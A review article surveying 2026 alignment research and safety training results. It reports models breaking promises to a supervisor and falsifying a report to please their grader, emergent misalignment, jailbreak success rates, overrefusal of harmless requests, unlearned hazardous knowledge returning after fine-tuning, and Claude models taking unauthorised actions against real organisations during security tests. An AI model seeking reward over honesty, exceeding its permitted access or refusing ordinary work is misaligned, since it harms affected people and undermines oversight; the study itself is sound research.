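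Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, took early and late checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; in the other's, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could either keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task.

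| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. It also widened in a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report. In most of the settings tested, the late checkpoint again sided more with the grader even on choices as trivial as single or double quotation marks. Neither quotation style is more honest or competent, so a preference for the grader's style is hard to explain except as siding with the grader.

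When a model has learned the wrong proxy, the usual fix is to add training cases where the proxy and the goal differ. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this will work for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward in the new cases too. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, such as reward-seeking. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 updates. If they all use one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task has as many chances to be reinforced as a general habit of predicting what the grader will reward. If the updates are spread evenly over 100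 kinds of task, each such trick has only 100 chances, while the general habit still has 10,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the same hypothesis. If it is right, more varied training, which helps with confounded features, could make reward-seeking worse.

The evidence for reward-seeking is narrower than the argument for it. Højmark and colleagues studied a single production run, mostly on short programming tasks, and their method alters the model it is meant to measure. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find it. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it casts more doubt on the assumption that all such training produces reward-seekers than on the o3 result.

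### Training that spreads or washes out

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of examples can change its behaviour far outside that set, an effect called emergent misalignment when the model becomes harmful. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, and *Nature* published the latest version of their paper in 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports rates of such answers of about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

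Fine-tuning on data other than code can also make a model misaligned. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%. Pushing the model's internal signals towards honesty raised the honesty score above its original level, but more than 20% of answers were still misaligned.

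One explanation is that fine-tuning adjusts something general because that is easier than learning a narrow exception. The survey describes work on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, in which researchers isolated a single direction in the activations. Adding it to a well-behaved model made as many as half of the responses misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model restored good behaviour. If good behaviour depends on something this easy to shift, a developer who fine-tunes a model for an unrelated purpose could shift it by accident.

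Trying to fix a model by adding good data may hide the damage from bad examples. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing good examples in with the bad, or fine-tuning on harmless data later, made models look normal in general tests. The misalignment came back when a prompt resembled the original training data.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji et al., 2024) argues that alignment is fragile for a more basic reason. It treats a language model as a compressed record of all its training data, in which the huge pre-training set outweighs the small alignment set. Further fine-tuning then disturbs the fit to the alignment data much more than the fit to the pre-training data, and the model tends to drift back towards its pre-trained behaviour, a tendency the paper calls elasticity. On this account, more alignment data would help, but how much depends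 on its size relative to the pre-training data. InstructGPT was trained on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, after pre-training on hundreds of billions of tokens.

The breadth of emergent misalignment also gives some hope, since good traits might spread the same way as bad ones. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic situations, which rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, improved models on many alignment tests outside the training data. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B with just 100 training steps. The trained model also better resisted prompts that pressed it to adopt a bad persona. The gains were much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough to teach those models much, and that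 newer models have less room to improve.

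## What has been tried, and how well does it work in 2026?

Since publishing the roadmap, Shanghai AI Lab has trained several models to show that safety can keep pace with capability. The models' safety training relies mainly on fitting behaviour to labelled data, although the lab presents the first model as a step beyond that.

### Training against verifiers

Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model that reads text and images and reasons in writing before it answers. The lab built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B in four stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions, which taught the model to reason in steps. The second was reinforcement learning, initially on general ability alone and then on safety, values and general ability together. The researchers chose this order because they had seen models become less safe when later trained on harder tasks.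 The third stage rewarded shorter reasoning, because models often wrote unsafe things while reasoning even when the final answer was safe. In the fourth, the model learned to search the web and to report how confident it was.

The lab reports average gains over the base model of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45% on seven general ones. These appear to be relative increases, because the gains in percentage points are smaller. The average on four safety benchmarks rose from 63.4% to 89.2%, and half of that gain came from one benchmark, which rose from 38.2% to 90.5%. The average on five general benchmarks rose from 61.2% to 68.9%. Instruction following got worse. The score on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. The failure rate therefore nearly doubled, from 13.7% to 25.1%, though the lab calls this "no significant drop".

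The lab says that older methods such as RLHF "simply learn human preferences", while its own training gives a model intrinsic safety reasoning. But the verifiers that supplied the rewards for safety and values were themselves trained on labelled answers. For the safety verifier, annotators sorted models' answers into six categories, such as "unsafe", "safe with warning" and "unnecessary refusal", and the lab fine-tuned a small model to reproduce their judgements. For the value verifier, experts in the humanities and social sciences drew up a taxonomy of situations, and GPT-4o wrote scenarios to fit it. The lab then trained a larger model on about 80,000 answers labelled "good" or "bad".

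Both verifiers act as reward models. Their labels have an advantage over pairwise comparisons, which cannot show whether both answers are bad. The separate category for unnecessary refusals also discourages a model from becoming safe by refusing everything. Still, the safety verifier agreed with the labels on only 85.7% of the lab's own test set, and reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever such a verifier scores highly. Only the training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, goes beyond preferences, and it isn't about values.

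As evidence of intrinsic safety, the lab measured how much information the model's internal signals carried about a safe reference answer at each point in its reasoning. The measure jumped at certain words, including "remember", "avoid" and "legal". This correlation could also appear in a model that had merely learned which words its verifier scores highly. The reference answers don't help distinguish the two explanations, because they were GPT-4o answers that the safety verifier had passed. A better test would be to change the internal signals and see whether the answer became unsafe.

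The safety verifier also judged the lab's jailbreak tests, in which attackers try to get round a model's safety training. It rated 95.4% of the model's answers harmless in single-turn attacks and 90.2% in longer conversations, compared with 79.4% and 60.6% for the base model. But when the researchers read some of the conversations, they found harmful content that the verifier had not scored as very harmful. The model scored lower on FLAMES, a set of adversarial questions in Chinese that test a model's values. There, a separate scorer rated 65.3% of its answers completely harmless, up from 39.1%.

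### Repairing failures in rounds

Verifiers and datasets can go out of date, because people find new attacks and each update to a model can weaken its old defences. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes a loop that repeats safety training on each new version of a model.

In each round, automated attackers try to get unsafe answers from the current model, and the loop keeps the attempts that succeed. It then runs short trials that pair each source of attacks with each training method, such as supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Up to two of the best pairs go on to full training. An AI research agent, GPT-4o, can then revise the training recipe, for instance by adding harmless requests if the model starts refusing too much.

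The loop accepts an update only if attack success falls and if benign compliance and instruction following each stay within three percentage points of the original model's scores. Comparing each update with the original model, rather than the previous round's, stops small losses from accumulating. The loop ends when no candidate passes, which happened after one accepted update for the lab's own Safin-1, two each for Qwen and Ministral, and three for DeepSeek.

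| Model | Attack success, familiar test (WildJailbreak) | Attack success, unseen multi-turn test (X-Teaming) | Benign compliance | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.05% → 0.45% | 80.50% → 16.98% | 96.0% → 98.8% | 83.8% → 86.9% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 85.15% → 2.60% | 100% → 27.67% | 96.0% → 93.2% | 71.2% → 66.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.15% → 0.70% | 98.74% → 37.74% | 96.4% → 98.4% | 87.4% → 88.4% |
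| Safin-1 (35B) | 2.10% → 0.35% | 64.78% → 43.40% | 88.4% → 85.6% | 72.2% → 73.7% |

The training requests came from the same collection as the familiar test, so the low figures on that test are not very surprising. X-Teaming is more informative because training did not use its attack method. Its mean attack success fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. Zheng and colleagues tested four frontier models in the same way, and attack success ranged from 56.69% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna to 84.85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. If the ReSI models had only memorised the attacks they trained on, an unfamiliar method should have worked about as well as before. They evidently learned something more general, though attackers still succeeded with between 17% and 43% of their targets.

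The comparison with frontier models probably makes the ReSI models look better than they are. GPT-4o used the same scoring guide to select the successful attacks for training, to supply safety rewards where the recipe used reinforcement learning, and to judge the final tests. The ReSI models, unlike the frontier models, had therefore been trained using the same judge that scored them. The judge also counted an attack as successful only if the answer fully met the harmful request, so an answer with some prohibited content could pass as safe.

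Choosing a new recipe for each model seems worthwhile. MAGIC, an existing method that trains an attacker and a defender against each other, did as well as ReSI on X-Teaming with Qwen, but it barely helped with DeepSeek, leaving attack success at 97.48%.

The losses also varied by model. Ministral and Safin-1 each lost 2.8 points in benign compliance, while Qwen and DeepSeek answered harmless requests more often. Ministral also lost 5.1 points on the science questions and 3.3 on a broad test of knowledge. All four models lost between 1.3 and 2.1 points on instruction following.

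Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison once, and they acknowledge that single runs do not establish statistical significance. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 50 or 60 points, but it could explain many of the small changes in capability. Chance also affects the loop's decisions, because the check on benign compliance uses 50 requests by default. For a model that answers 96% of harmless requests, the standard error is then about 2.8 points, nearly as large as the loss the loop allows. Some of the requests used in the loop's checks also appear in the final tests of benign compliance and instruction following, so those scores are not independent evidence.

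### Moving hazardous knowledge out of the network

A model that refuses a request may still contain the information needed to answer it. The Safin Team's *Safin-1.5* (2026), another October paper from the lab, includes a test of how long unlearning lasts. The researchers applied RMU, which disrupts a model's internal signals on hazardous topics, to Safin-1. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, fell from 82.6% to 56.9%. After ordinary further training on 250 million tokens, it rose back to 81.7%.

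*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods like RMU suppress the expression of knowledge but leave the knowledge itself in the network. The paper's alternative, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

REX first finds the experts that the router uses much more for hazardous text than for general text. It copies them and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text can change only the copies and general text can change only the original experts, while the router learns to keep the two kinds of text apart. The original experts gradually lose their hazardous knowledge because they are no longer trained on it. The developer then deletes the copies and uses a light round of RMU to remove what hazardous knowledge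 remains. For Safin-1, the Safin Team added 16 removable experts to the 256 in each layer, and one deletion covered both biology and cybersecurity.

The developer stores the deleted experts. For each later update, it puts them back, trains the whole network and deletes them again, so that the deletion also removes most of the hazardous knowledge that training revives.

| Version of Safin-1 | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
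|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.6% | 58.3% | 82.3% |
| After RMU | 56.9% | 32.7% | 82.0% |
| After RMU and further training | 81.7% | 47.2% | 82.4% |
| After REX | 36.2% | 29.5% | 78.9% |
| After REX and further training, with the removable experts put back during training | 40.8% | 32.5% | 80.2% |
| After REX and further training, without them | 64.0% | 41.8% | 80.7% |

Random guessing would score 25% on both tests of hazardous knowledge. If a model guesses at random on every question it can't answer, an accuracy of 40.8% means it can answer about 21% of the questions, down from 77% for the original model. REX slightly reduced general knowledge, while RMU barely changed it.

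The RMU in this comparison used the same settings as the light clean-up in REX, so a stronger version might have started lower. In a harder test on another model, Qwen3.5, Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine other unlearning methods. After the same amount of further training, the score on the biology test rose from 44.1% to 78.3% for the best of those methods and from 32.4% to 42.8% for REX.

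The last row of the table matters most for open models. Jin and colleagues justify REX partly by pointing out that people routinely fine-tune open models after release. Those people have only the public version, without the removable experts, and ordinary further training on that version brought accuracy back up to 64.0%, undoing about 60% of the removal. Somebody who wanted the knowledge back could train on biology texts instead. REX is therefore much better at protecting a developer's own updates than at protecting a released model. The developer also keeps a full version for authorised users, which scored 82.8% on the biology test and would need guarding.

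### Safe answers without reasons

Safin-1.5 combines REX and ReSI with the "Safety State" introduced in its predecessor, the Safin Team's *Safin-1* (2026). The Safety State is a learned block of memory that the model can use at any point in a text and that a developer can attach or remove. The team trained only this new block, using supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests with safe answers and harmless requests with helpful ones, and kept the rest of the network fixed. The Safety State reduced average jailbreak success by 42.3% in a model with 4 billion parameters and by 52.3% in one with 35 billion.

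X-Teaming attacks succeeded 32.08% of the time against the combined model, Safin-1.5, down from 64.78% against Safin-1. Safin-1.5's benign compliance was 86.80%, the lowest of the six models compared. It at least partly refused 33 of 250 harmless requests, while no frontier model refused more than three.

Most of the problem arose during safety training. The model's benign compliance was 95.20% with REX but before ReSI, and the ReSI loop lowered it by 8.4 points. A three-point limit measured from that starting model should have blocked such an update. Either the team used a different limit or reference model, or much of the drop did not show up on the small validation set.

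*Safin-1.5* acknowledges a deeper limit. The resulting alignment "remains primarily empirical", because a model learns safe responses from data about risks without necessarily establishing why a response is safe. To address this, the team uses a tool that translates a problem into formal logic and has a symbolic solver look for a proof. With it, the model reached 91.8% accuracy across four logic benchmarks. But the tool runs only on questions about whether a claim follows from given premises. It did not check any of the model's refusals, and turning "this answer is safe" into premises that a solver can use would be a large task.

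In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is also exploring ways to train models to understand why its principles matter. A model might instead learn to recite reasons because a grader rewards them. To tell the difference, researchers would need situations where the principle and the grader favour different actions, like those Højmark and colleagues used to detect reward-seeking.

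### Frontier models outside the benchmarks

Jailbreak tests measure whether a model gives in to somebody who wants something harmful, but in the most troubling incidents of 2026, nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The test set-up described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

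Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at only the 9.2 million that showed enough sign of internet access, and found no other case as severe. This gives some reassurance that such incidents have been rare, but it doesn't show how often a model would do this if it had the chance.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives a better idea of the rate. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. In both sets of tests the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards included in Anthropic's general releases, so the results are a better guide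 to what training alone had achieved than to what an ordinary customer would see.

Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the reason. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have recognised that they were in a test. Good behaviour in the test is consistent with both explanations, but only improved training would give much reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere.

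Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. It still argues that unknown, severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the report, notes that the company had raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

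The evaluation organisation METR reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the low rating is only weak evidence that training instilled the intended values, and the rating could change as models become more capable. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.
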